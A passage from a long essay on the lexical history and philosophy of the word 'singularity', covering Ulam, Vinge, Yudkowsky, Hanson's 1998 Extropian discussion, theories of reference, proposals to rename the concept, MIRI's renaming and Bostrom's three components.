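According to Yudkowsky's letter, "singularity" first described a function that goes to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, then a breakdown in people's ability to understand the future, and then infinity again. He blames the return to infinity on what people did after Vinge "invented the term". Some projected graphs of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, until computers matched the raw processing power of a brain, and got a date of 2035. Others, including Yudkowsky, "half-seriously", asked what would happen once computers did the research. If one doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, the result is a finite-time singularity, in which any number of doublings fits into four years because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4. Yudkowsky thought that people had merged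 the two ideas and begun to call any chart that goes to infinity a singularity, even a chart of world population.

This is a lexical history, so readers can check it. Its claim that Vinge was the first futurist to use the word conflicts with Ulam's memoir of von Neumann, which had already been in print for forty-two years. Ulam's sentence also resembles Swaine's definition more than Yudkowsky's, since it is about accelerating technology and does not mention intelligence. Ulam may also have had the failure of prediction in mind. On the next page he describes von Neumann's forecasts, which drew on a deep knowledge of ancient history, as "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first known, and a singularity is a point that the extension cannot reach. If Ulam chose both terms with care, which nobody can now establish,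 he had already used the word for a place where extrapolation fails.

Yudkowsky could appeal to Vinge's own view. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction excerpts, Vinge acknowledged Ulam's sentence and agreed that much of it was like what he had been saying. But he called von Neumann's notion "not quite the same thing", because he still considered superhuman intelligence essential, as he had in 1993. So Vinge may well have been the first to use the word in the sense that requires superhuman intelligence. But this no longer counts against Swaine, because whether Ulam's use comes first depends on whether greater-than-human intelligence is part of the meaning, which the history was supposed to decide. Smart, who defines the singularity by the speed of change, wrote in 2001 that von Neumann may have been the first to use the term.

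A search for the earliest use could go back further still, to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes him writing in 1873 about "singular points" in nature and human life, where an imperceptible difference decides which way events will go and "prediction… becomes impossible". His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". He also used the word "singularities" in the same essay, applying the mathematical idea to unpredictability in human affairs a century before Vinge. On his usage, the assassination that set off the First World War would be a better example of a singularity than any computer, and nobody in the later dispute would accept that meaning as the correct one.

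The question came up again on 30 July 2001, on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. One member, Spike Jones, had written that Yudkowsky's definition, the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, made him realise he had misunderstood the term. Harvey Newstrom replied that he remembered a more generic meaning. Any exponential curve soon becomes almost vertical, he wrote, and nobody can predict what lies beyond that point. He thought self-modifying AI could bring this about, but so could runaway nanotechnology or "the advent of a true religion". He asked whether anyone else remembered the word this way or whether he was having false memories.

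By then Yudkowsky had replied by posting his letter from the previous year, which claimed that Vinge was first. Another member, Zero Powers, was "pretty sure" that Vinge had coined the term in a lecture, and linked to the 1993 paper. Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence there soon after naming the event, so anyone who followed the link could have found it. Newstrom and Yudkowsky had both appealed to the original meaning but reached different answers, and neither mentioned the 1958 memoir.

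That evening Corbin said he had been using "Singularity" for a few moments of global transformation and lowercase "singularity" for a single entity that rapidly transcends its former state. He admitted that neither matched Vinge's usage very well, "but there may be no going back". A few hours later he asked Broderick how people ought to use the term, so in less than sixteen hours the discussion had moved from the word's original meaning to how it should be used.

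### Whether the first use binds later ones

Even if Vinge had been first in every sense, showing that Swaine was wrong to use the word differently in 1999 would also require the premise that the first meaning has authority over later ones. Anissimov seems to have held something like this view. He was media director of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, when he appeared on a podcast that Danaylov (2010) introduced in *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*. An opponent, the pseudonymous Singularity Utopia (2013), reports in *Singularity Defined and Refined* that Anissimov advised people to stick to the "original documents" about the singularity. Singularity Utopia, who advocates a world without scarcity, compares this loyalty to the biblical warning against adding to a prophecy or taking anything from it.

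Singularity Utopia replies that meanings change. "Awful" once meant full of awe. "Egregious", from the Latin for "flock", once described someone who stood out from the flock for being good, and now describes something outstandingly bad. A person who writes "an egregious error" today is not misusing English. These examples show that a word's first use does not settle its present meaning. Yudkowsky's letter also supports this, since he admits that people often used "singularity" the way Swaine did.

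In some fields, the first use does have authority. When two zoologists have named the same species, their code normally keeps the older name. But zoologists adopted that rule themselves to keep names stable, and their code allows exceptions when a forgotten name would displace a familiar one. Futurists have not adopted such a rule, though if they did, whether one of them had broken it would be a matter of fact.

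The best reason for keeping to an old meaning is practical. *Against The Singularity*, a web essay by a critic of the idea, accepts that redefining the term is "not necessarily bad" but complains that it leaves critics without a fixed claim to argue against. If a futurist predicts a singularity in one sense and meets every objection by switching to another, nobody can hold her to her prediction. This is a good reason to announce a change of meaning, but hardly a reason to forbid one. The original meaning also matters to anyone reading an old text. To check Vinge's 1993 forecast, which ran from 2005 to 2030, a reader has to use "singularity" as he did. A reader who substitutes Kurzweil's definition misreads Vinge, so in this limited sense a word in a document does have a correct meaning.

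Some people who know about Ulam still prefer Vinge's meaning, which suggests that being first is not what persuades them. *What the Singularity Actually Means* (Magnus, 2026) is a recent example. (Magnus is the AI assistant of the writer Daniel Miessler, who supplied the thesis and structure and had the assistant do the historical research and write the prose.) The essay dates the word to 1958 but presents Vinge's 1993 definition as the one "worth keeping", on the ground that it is about human blindness to the future and not about what machines can do. That may be an excellent reason for choosing a definition, but it doesn't depend on which meaning came first.

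Singularity Utopia does not consistently hold that meanings are open either. The same article mentions "incorrect definitions of the Singularity" and says that Vinge and Kurzweil "don't fully comprehend" it, because they think it will be unknowable. This is puzzling if words mean whatever people make them mean, since Vinge could hardly fail to comprehend a definition he had stipulated himself. He could fail to comprehend the singularity only if it were something separate from his definition, as a disease is separate from a doctor's description of it.

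### Earth's Singularity

Yudkowsky had put that thought more clearly in 1998. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* introduces a discussion that the economist Robin Hanson had arranged because conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine one idea well. By 11 September he was frustrated that people kept defending their own concepts, and he wrote that he had asked about Vinge's "exactly to avoid this elephant that becomes all things to all people". Hanson thought Yudkowsky's analysis relied on assumptions too unusual to represent what Vinge probably meant. If neither Vinge nor anyone else would defend Vinge's claims, Hanson would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis.

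Yudkowsky replied an hour later that Hanson was treating the singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind. "For me, the Singularity is a real event that happens to a civilization", he wrote, and people's conceptions of it matter only so far as they describe real events accurately. He applied this to his own detailed account of a "seed AI", a program that improves its own design. If the singularity came about through changes to human brains instead, he said, his account would be irrelevant, however rational it had seemed. He thought Vinge had noticed the singularity, not invented it. He said Hanson could ask about Vinge's singularity, but that he himself was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity".

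Two philosophers had by then worked out the theory of reference that best supports this reply. Kripke, in lectures of 1970 that became *Naming and Necessity*, argued that a name can refer to someone about whom its users are badly mistaken. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt did the work and Gödel stole the manuscript. If "Gödel" meant "whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", people who use the name would have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought it obvious that they would have been talking about Gödel and saying something false about him. On his account, the name refers to Gödel because others gave it to him and passed it on from speaker to speaker.

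Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words like "water" in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, which he abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart, and both populations might have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet Putnam argued that the word already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. People on Earth used "water" for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff in their lakes, and chemists discovered decades later that a liquid has to be H₂O to count as the same.

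If that is right, some definitions can be false. A chemist of 1750 who defined water as a simple element was making a false claim about water, not proposing a use for a word, and he would have been wrong even if every chemist in Europe had agreed with him. Gold raised the same difficulty for Robinson's account, which could not fully resolve it. A defender of the correct-meaning view can argue that the singularity is like water in 1750, in that Vinge and his successors have all been talking about one thing, each with partial and perhaps mistaken beliefs, and we will find out later which of them was right.

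Not all philosophers accept Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth, but even if he is right, his argument does not apply to "singularity." "Water" refers to H₂O because people had samples of H₂O, which they drank and pointed to, and which caused them to talk as they did. Nobody has pointed to a singularity, and a future event cannot have caused anyone to use a word in 1983. Tracing the word back from speaker to speaker, as Kripke suggests, leads to Vinge's conference panel or to a conversation between Ulam and von Neumann, and no singularity was present at either.

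A defender might offer the origin of human beings as a sample, since Vinge's 1993 paper compares the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. "Singularity" would then mean any event of the same kind. But that origin belongs to many kinds of event. It was the arrival of a cleverer species, the start of faster change, and a development that no chimpanzee could have foreseen. Samples of water turned out to share a chemical structure that explains how they behave, but nobody has found anything comparable that would pick out one of these kinds as the right one. The defender therefore has to choose among them, which amounts to choosing among the rival definitions of "singularity".

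### Neptune and Vulcan

People can refer to things they have never encountered. Astronomers can discuss the total solar eclipse of 2 August 2027 because a description giving the kind of event and its date is enough to identify it. Kripke also allowed for this, since he thought a description could fix what a name refers to without giving the name's meaning. One of his examples was Neptune.

In 1846 the French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier concluded that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off its calculated path, and worked out where that planet must be. On 23 September Johann Galle pointed the Berlin observatory's telescope at the place and found Neptune within one degree of the prediction. But Le Verrier had overestimated the planet's average distance from the Sun, which he put at about 36 times the Earth's when it is about 30, and its mass, which he put at roughly twice the true value.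 These were mistakes about Neptune, because the description "the planet that disturbs Uranus" already referred to it.

Thirteen years later Le Verrier tried again. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and he proposed that one or more unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit were responsible. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a small dark disc cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him and believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, often during eclipses, and some thought they had seen it. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the shift without an extra planet, and the name "Vulcan" turned out never to have referred to anything.

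The same man had proposed both planets by the same kind of argument, and people could discuss either one sensibly before anyone looked for it. An astronomer could not have learned from analyzing the words that one planet existed and the other did not. Likewise, Yudkowsky's phrase "Earth's Singularity" may turn out to refer to something, as "Neptune" did, but calling the singularity a real event does not make it one.

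"Singularity" is also less clearly defined than either planet was. Le Verrier's descriptions were tied to measured discrepancies, and astronomers agreed on what they were looking for. In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky listed four features of his own conception: intelligence above the human level, positive feedback, new basic rules, and an outcome that people cannot know in advance. A future could have only some of these. If human engineers did all the improving, machines might become far more intelligent than people without positive feedback. A society could also change its basic rules while remaining fairly predictable. Someone has to decide how many of the four features an event needs to count as a singularity.

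Waiting to see what happens would not settle the word's correct meaning either. Suppose that the pace of invention outruns human understanding in 2040, and that the first machine more intelligent than any person appears in 2060. Swaine's description fits the first event and Yudkowsky's fits the second, and no further fact about the 2040s or 2060s would show which of them is *the* singularity. People would still have to choose a description. Once they have settled on one that fits exactly one event, Yudkowsky is right that everything else they believe about it is true or false regardless of what Vinge thought.

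Hanson gave critics a fixed target by restricting the discussion to Vinge's concept, but this also made the inquiry depend on what Vinge had meant, and Vinge had little time to explain. Yudkowsky pointed out that some criticisms would apply to any version. If there were "no big wins in intelligence", meaning that extra intelligence brings only small advantages, this would undermine his own version of the singularity and probably Vinge's too. That objection is about the world, so it can be investigated without deciding whose singularity it refutes.

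### Arguing about how to use the word

Even if neither history nor the future event supplies a correct meaning, Yudkowsky and Swaine may still have had something to argue about. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people can mean different things by a word and still genuinely disagree, because each is pressing for a way of using it. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation. The parties typically use the word without openly discussing what it should mean, and may not notice that their disagreement is about usage.

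Their stock examples include whether horses can be "athletes" and whether waterboarding is "torture". Two people may know exactly what an interrogator did to a prisoner and still argue fiercely over whether it was torture. They would not settle the matter by agreeing to say "torture₁" and "torture₂" for their two meanings. Laws, treaties and public outrage are attached to the existing word, so it matters a great deal what people apply it to.

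Ten years later, *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) separated disputes over what a word does mean from disputes over what it should mean, and used the term "negotiation" only for the second kind. Yudkowsky's letter is mostly of the first kind, since it openly discusses the word and makes claims about its history. But it does more than report that Vinge meant one thing and that many people now meant another. By adding what the word "really means", Yudkowsky also seems to have been asking the magazine's readers to use it his way. Singularity Utopia provides a clearer case of negotiation. Singularity Utopia often met people who thought the singularity had already happened, and blamed Singularity University, an organisation that taught courses on new technology, for suggesting that it was merely "dramatic technological change". If one person calls the iPhone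 the singularity and another denies it, both know what an iPhone can do, so they may well be arguing over whether the word should apply to it.

The outcome had practical consequences for Yudkowsky and Anissimov, who worked for an institute with "Singularity" in its name. If the public took the word to mean faster gadgets, people would misunderstand what the institute was worried about and perhaps see no reason to support it. Wanting to prevent that is a respectable motive for defending a definition, and would have been even if Ulam's memoir had turned up in the magazine's next issue. But saying what the word "really means" presents that motive as a fact about the word. Swaine could check the supposed fact and find fault with it without learning why Yudkowsky cared.

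Plunkett and Sundell usually argue only that a particular quarrel can plausibly be analyzed as a negotiation, without claiming to have proved it. That is enough to show that two people who genuinely disagree need not mean the same thing by their words. They also allow that people may negotiate over a word just to pass the time, in which case neither proposal need be better than the other. Their critic Teresa Marques goes further in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, arguing that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The case of the singularity gives her some support, since two readers of Yudkowsky's letter could agree to keep the word for the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and still disagree about whether to hasten or prevent it.

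## The view that the word should be replaced

Yudkowsky and Anissimov defended one meaning of "singularity" against the others. Some of their contemporaries thought the word itself was the problem, and that people who cared about the idea should find another name for it.

### An image of infinity

In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and 13 did, according to the introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One of them, Peter McCluskey, thought the idea did some good, because most people expect the future to continue in a straight line and talk of a singularity jolts them into expecting an S-shaped curve, on which change starts slowly, becomes steep and then levels off. But he believed the word's mathematical overtones pushed people with apocalyptic leanings further, towards expecting a square wave, which jumps from one level to another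 and, unlike an S-curve, leaves people no time to notice what is happening and respond. McCluskey hoped it was not too late to rename the concept "the transcendence" or "the transcension".

Vinge largely agreed. In his reply, he said the word's greatest weakness was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he "certainly did not mean". He liked "the transcendence", although he noticed that people sometimes connect it with religious transformations.

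He had good reason to worry about that. In the same discussion, Broderick listed three versions of the singularity that the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg had distinguished. Sandberg called the most mystical one, in which people change into something completely unknowable, "the Transcension". In his comment, reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), Broderick quotes Sandberg as calling this version the most dangerous because people so easily come to see it as destiny. McCluskey had proposed the name as a cure for apocalyptic thinking, but Sandberg was already using it for the most apocalyptic version.

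Another contributor, Alexander Chislenko, preferred "Concept Horizon". He liked its reference to an observer, its many possible points of entry and its "ever-elusive position". A sailor at the top of a mast sees further than one on deck, and the horizon moves as the ship does. The name therefore prompts people to ask whose understanding has reached its limit.

In a message of 19 September 1998 that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians' mailing list, Vinge granted that a person who became more than human would see the singularity as a horizon, but he still preferred the word "singularity". People had adapted to earlier technological horizons because human minds are flexible, but he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. "Horizon" also suggested to him that the traveller who arrives on the other side is the same one who set out. He compared the change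 to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. That difference is so large that the image of a horizon no longer seemed to fit, even though one could say that the embryo had merely been enhanced.

Vinge defended his word by predicting how large the change would be. If people adapt easily to superhuman intelligence, Chislenko's term will have been the better one. Neither man could know in 1998 whether they would, so the two could reasonably choose different words.

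The same thing happened when Brad Templeton, an internet publisher who had released one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, asked for suggestions in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004). Templeton complained that the term was wrong for people who knew the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. He expected a continuous change, like the development of language, in which nobody could identify the second when speech became capable of Shakespeare. One reader, Brian Atkins, replied that the change might not be gradual. If a machine improved itself fast enough, he argued, people would look back on "75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed", and the mathematical word would fit quite well.

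Templeton wanted a name that suggested both acceleration and a blind corner, which a driver cannot see around until she reaches it. His readers proposed "technological phase change", by analogy with melting ice, "tipping point", and "the point of anthesis", which is when a flower opens. Broderick considered "the Curtain" and "the Wall" but found that neither conveyed acceleration, so he proposed "the Spike".

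Broderick had been promoting the name "the Spike" for eight years. In December 1996, he told the Extropians that his forthcoming book would be called *The Spike*, a term he thought was shorter than Vinge's and easier for readers without a background in physics or mathematics. He and his publisher hoped for a huge audience, so the new word "might start to take off as well". In *Better word than "singularity" - "The Takeoff"* (2008), Templeton called "the Spike" plain wrong, because a spike comes down as sharply as it goes up. By then he had chosen "the Takeoff", which conveys a sudden acceleration into a new realm and which people in the field already used when they distinguished "hard" takeoffs from "soft" ones. He also mentioned that Kurzweil had ignored his advice and given "singularity" a big boost.

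### Too many meanings

The Canadian futurist George Dvorsky had a different complaint, that virtually everyone had a personal definition of "singularity". In *The Singularity is not what you think*, Dvorsky (2008) called it "a very polluted term" and proposed keeping it only for a blind spot in people's ability to predict. On this account, anyone who says the singularity will be a hard takeoff is offering a hypothesis about what lies in the blind spot. If the hypothesis is right, people should call the event a hard takeoff and stop using "singularity". Dvorsky expected this to happen as the event came closer and people learned more about it.

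People sometimes keep a placeholder name after they learn what it stands for. Wilhelm Röntgen chose the name "X-rays" in 1895 because he did not know what his rays were. Within two decades physicists established that they were electromagnetic waves of very short wavelength, but hospitals still use the name. This has done no harm because nobody thinks the X is a theory about the rays. "Singularity" is a riskier placeholder because many people take it as a theory about the future.

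The computer scientist Nick Szabo went further and called the singularity an incoherent and basically religious idea. He argued that growth cannot continue forever with a limited supply of particles, so every steep curve must eventually flatten. He asked why anyone would call it a singularity if, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks said, it was a period rather than a point. He also thought that if the word meant a time past which people cannot predict, the stock market was already a rolling singularity.

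Each of these arguments addresses a different sense of the word. The limit on particles counts against a quantity becoming infinite, but not against machines improving machines for thirty years and then stopping. The comparison with the stock market counts against some versions of the prediction horizon, though the comparison is loose because people expect to understand tomorrow's share prices. Szabo gave good reasons to doubt that any one event will have all the features people associate with the word. But a word with several clear senses is ambiguous, which is a smaller fault than incoherence. A writer becomes incoherent only by combining the senses into a contradiction, such as the claim that growth will be both infinite and finite.

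### From "infinite" to "very fast"

The meaning of "singularity" seemed to shift during *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate between Dvorsky and the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam. Naam took the word in its mathematical sense, as "a divide-by-zero moment". He thought that people could in principle build machines smarter than themselves, but that no graph would go to infinity when they did. Dvorsky answered that "no one is claiming that" and that the idea was that machine intelligence would reach a very high value fairly quickly. Naam replied that, in that case, people should stop using the word.

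Dvorsky was right that most people who used the word no longer meant infinity, if they ever had, but "no one" was too strong. Yudkowsky had written about infinitely many doublings within four years, if only half-seriously, and one of Templeton's readers made the same calculation in 2008 and called the result "a true singularity, worthy of the name". Naam worried that people who no longer meant infinity had kept the awe that belongs to it. He complained that people offered the singularity as an answer to illness, climate change and poverty.

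The American philosopher Charles Stevenson had described this mechanism in a 1938 paper, "Persuasive Definitions". He distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, which determines what it applies to, from its emotive meaning, its power to express and arouse feelings. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning but leaves the emotive meaning largely unchanged, and so redirects people's feelings towards something new. Suppose people call someone "cultured" if he is widely read and knows the arts, and they admire him for it. A critic who cares more about imagination than reading then announces that the true meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. If listeners accept the definition, they start to admire imaginative people, although she has given them no reason to. Stevenson noticed that "true" and "real" often accompany such definitions, and he allowed that people may make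 them without realising it.

With "singularity", the change could happen like this. A futurist tells an audience that technology is heading for a singularity, and they imagine a quantity that passes every limit. They conclude that any problem they can name will be solved, which would follow if the power to solve problems really were infinite. A critic objects that nothing physical becomes infinite. The futurist agrees and explains that "singularity" just means very fast progress. The audience accepts this more modest forecast but still assumes that every problem will be solved.

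That assumption is no longer justified. Naam pointed out that on many interesting problems, exponentially more computing power brings only roughly linear progress. For example, suppose a shipping firm finds the best combination of parcels for a plane by having a program check every combination. Each extra parcel doubles the number of combinations. If the firm's computer can manage 50 parcels overnight, one that is a thousand times faster can manage about 60, and one that is a million times faster about 70. A computer of infinite speed could handle any number. In practice the firm would look for a better method, or accept a good combination that might not be the best, so the example does not show that fast computers are useless. But describing a computer as "very fast" leaves open how much anyone will gain from it, because the gain differs from problem to problem.

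Stevenson's account does not fit everyone who used the word. Vinge disowned the infinity when asked about it. Dvorsky was not holding on to the word for its emotional force either, because later in the same debate he agreed that it was time to retire it. He observed that it describes what people do not know instead of what they do, and he preferred "intelligence explosion". Stevenson's account fits listeners better. They may keep their first impression even if every speaker is careful, and the usual remedy, a clearer definition, changes only the descriptive meaning. This is the best argument for replacing the word instead of explaining it again.

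### The Singularity Institute changes its name

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked, had the most at stake. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It gave a mainly commercial reason for the change. Singularity University had acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, the previous December, and the institute had agreed as part of the deal to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations (MIRI, 2013).

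But the institute had doubts before the sale. In *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012), a post on LessWrong, it asked readers for ideas because the word might be "keeping us away from many of the people we care most about reaching". According to the post, someone had sent an AI researcher a summary of the institute's concerns. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves of accelerating change. The institute was worried about an intelligence explosion, which does not depend on those curves.

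The post suggested some names, including the Center for AI Safety, the I.J. Good Institute and A.I. Impacts Research. It also said that the institute would almost certainly not change its name within a year, which turned out to be wrong.

The institute eventually chose a name that gives very little indication of its beliefs. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) reported that market research had found this to be "a feature, not a bug". Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI's new website was meant to reflect a move from "movement-building" to technical research, and a rousing name was presumably less useful for research than it had been for building a movement.

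The Singularity Institute's change of name did not provide a new word for the idea. A reader commenting on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* asked whether there was "any other snappy term" for very big changes through exponential improvement in many technologies. "Machine intelligence" did not suit his purpose because he was interested in accelerating change and not particularly in machines that think.

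Academic writers were meanwhile centring the discussion on Good's old term. The philosopher David Chalmers kept "singularity" in the title of his 2010 paper, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", but wrote that he would use the word only for an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. He stated his main argument without it. In simplified form, he argued that there will be human-level AI, that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this in turn will lead to AI far more intelligent still. A critic can reject any of these steps without taking a view on the word. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, and his colleague Anna Salamon used Good's term in the title of a 2012 chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import".

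### Whether a new name helps

Defenders of "singularity" reply that a striking name attracts people to a question they would otherwise ignore. Yudkowsky told the Extropians in 1996 that a snappy name and a simple definition were "a memetic advantage", meaning that they help an idea spread. McCluskey accepted part of this when he said that the idea jolts people out of expecting more of the same. But a striking name can also draw attention to a different question, as it did for the AI researcher who wrote back about Kurzweil.

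Another of Templeton's readers, who signed himself Steve, argued that a name need not describe anything. He wrote that people who do not understand 1/x can still learn what the word means, and that all they need is a pronounceable label not already in use. The history of "Big Bang" supports him. The astronomer Fred Hoyle coined the phrase on British radio in 1949 for a theory he rejected, and it misleadingly suggests an explosion at one place in space. In 1993 the magazine *Sky & Telescope* held a competition to replace it, and the judges decided that none of the more than 13,000 entries was better. Cosmologists manage well with the misleading name because they share a theory, and a student who pictures an explosion will eventually learn from the equations that the picture is wrong. People who talk about the singularity share no such theory, so a wrong picture can last much longer among them.

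Substitutes can also become ambiguous. In 2012 Smart, who had defined the singularity by the speed of change, published a "transcension hypothesis", according to which advanced civilisations withdraw from the visible universe into extremely small and dense regions of space. McCluskey had meant something quite different by "transcension". "Takeoff" has been far more successful, but people mostly use it for the speed of the change rather than for the event, as Templeton wanted. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the usual rate, so a newspaper reader who heard that experts expected a slow takeoff would probably think they meant something much slower.

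The philosopher Herman Cappelen gives a more general reason for doubt in his 2018 book *Fixing Language*. He thinks a public word's meaning depends on how people introduced it, how experts and millions of other speakers have used it since, and what the world is like. Nobody knows all of these facts, and nobody controls them. Cappelen concludes that people who try to change a word's meaning cannot know whether they will succeed, although he thinks they should keep trying.

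The proposals to replace "singularity" mostly support his view. Broderick published a book with his term, "the Spike", on the cover, but the term never caught on. Templeton knew Kurzweil well enough to advise him but could not change his mind. Kurzweil probably did more than anyone to shape what the public understands by "singularity", but even he could not control how readers understood him. He said that growth rates would remain finite, yet people still associate his name with infinity. The institute dropped the word in 2013, but others kept using it, including, in recent years, the heads of AI companies.

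Cappelen's argument is about public words, and it is easier to control what one means in one's own writing. Mark Pinder replied to him in 2021 that people who want to improve a concept can aim to change what speakers mean on particular occasions, which speakers can control. Chalmers did this in one sentence near the start of his paper, and readers who object that growth must stay finite are not objecting to anything he said. Anyone unsure what "intelligence explosion" meant could also look up Good's 1965 passage. The term has become standard among specialists, but it is no use to people who want to talk about the general pace of invention, and "explosion" is also a metaphor, one that makes the process sound sudden. It did not displace "singularity" in public, and the book that included Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter was called *Singularity Hypotheses*.

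## How arguments about the word hid disagreements about change

In 1998 Hanson had tried a different remedy, which was to keep the word "singularity" but hold everyone to Vinge's use of it. He did this in the same discussion where McCluskey and Chislenko proposed new names. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, allowed each commentator up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings. Vinge answered all thirteen comments, and from 6 to 20 September anybody could join in on the Extropians' mailing list. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson had also invited Good, who sent nothing.

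Even with a fixed subject, three commenters answered different questions, so a reader could accept all their views without contradiction. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought that most of humanity would not take part, and that any small group that advanced out of everyone else's sight would still need protection from envious neighbours. David Brin, another novelist, saw the idea as the latest in a long line of hopes for transcendence. He also wanted it to come true, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that he thought people needed to become wiser quickly. Sandberg asked whether new technology would spread quickly enough to stop rich groups from pulling away from poor ones.

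In a post from 11 September, collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson complained that many people expect big, fast change but few agree on what it is or why they expect it. He wrote that discussions soon fragment into lists of possibilities, and no single view gets enough criticism for anyone to make progress.

Vinge had noticed the same thing, writing on 16 September that discussions of his work usually spread to quite different matters. He reduced his view to the claims that people will plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He left open what the world would then look like and how quickly it would change. For planning purposes he listed three outcomes: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a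 hard takeoff and a soft takeoff.

About half an hour later, Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention, but he now thought Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come, but these were not part of his concept, and Hanson thought he was unwilling to defend them.

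Two days after that, Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible. In it, the Singularity appears to one man after another, and each sees it "as if he himself had invented it". Vinge, a mathematician, sees models break down. Hanson, an economist, sees a revolution that will be rapid but knowable, like all the others. Yudkowsky, who loves intelligence, sees it tearing up the foundations of the world. The parody is funny and probably fair about professional habits, but it relies on Yudkowsky's belief, evident in his remarks about "Earth's Singularity", that everyone was looking at the same thing.

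The confusion also made it awkward for sceptics to state their doubts. In the 2001 thread about what the word had originally meant, E. Shaun Russell, an officer of the Extropy Institute, wrote that he found it hard to say conclusively that he did not believe in the Singularity. He had to say instead that he did not believe in "a Yudkowskian Singularity, a Smart Singularity, and various other forms". Behind this list was a single factual doubt. He thought theorists overlooked human adaptability, which had so far kept pace with technological change. That counts against the claim that change will outrun people's ability to follow it, but not against the claim that machines will design better machines.

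### Banning the word

Chalmers, who had kept "singularity" in a title while arguing without it, described a general method for such cases a year later in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). A rough way to detect a verbal dispute, such as Albert and Barry's quarrel over the falling tree, is to ask whether the parties would agree about the facts if they agreed on the meaning of the key word. Two astronomers who settle on a meaning for "planet" will then agree about Pluto. Two people who mean the same by "killed" may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy. But parties often cannot agree on a meaning, so Chalmers proposed the method of elimination, which does not require them to:

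1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary about which the parties still disagree, and not just because they understand one of its words differently.
3. Check that this disagreement was part of the original one.

The dispute was at least partly substantive if there is such a sentence, and wholly verbal if there is none. The first two steps resemble Yudkowsky's game of taboo. The third step is necessary because any two people disagree about something. Albert and Barry may also disagree about whether the tree was rotten, but answering that would not help resolve their quarrel.

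Chalmers allows that some words, perhaps including "ought", may be so basic that people who give them up have no vocabulary left to state their disagreement. The method would then miss a real dispute. "Singularity" is not that kind of word, since people can talk about machines, dates, rates of progress and failed forecasts without it.

### Bostrom's three components

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, began his comment by separating three things that "the singularity" might mean:

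- **Verticality:** a time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of artificial intelligence that surpasses human beings.
- **Unpredictability:** a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to Bostrom to believe in Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability, but had not made clear whether all three were part of the definition of "singularity." Bostrom therefore asked whether, if only the first two came true, people should say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about it.

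Suppose that machines surpass people in 2050, that technology then changes at enormous speed, and that analysts had correctly described most of the consequences in 2040. One historian concludes that there was no singularity. Another concludes that there was one, but that it was more predictable than Vinge had expected. If an editor bans the word, both will write the same history, with the same machines, dates and successful forecasts, because they agree about what happened. The editor could still ask how Vinge used the word in 1993, or how historians ought to use it, which would start a metalinguistic negotiation. Bostrom likewise called his question "purely verbal", though worth clearing up so that people did not talk past one another.

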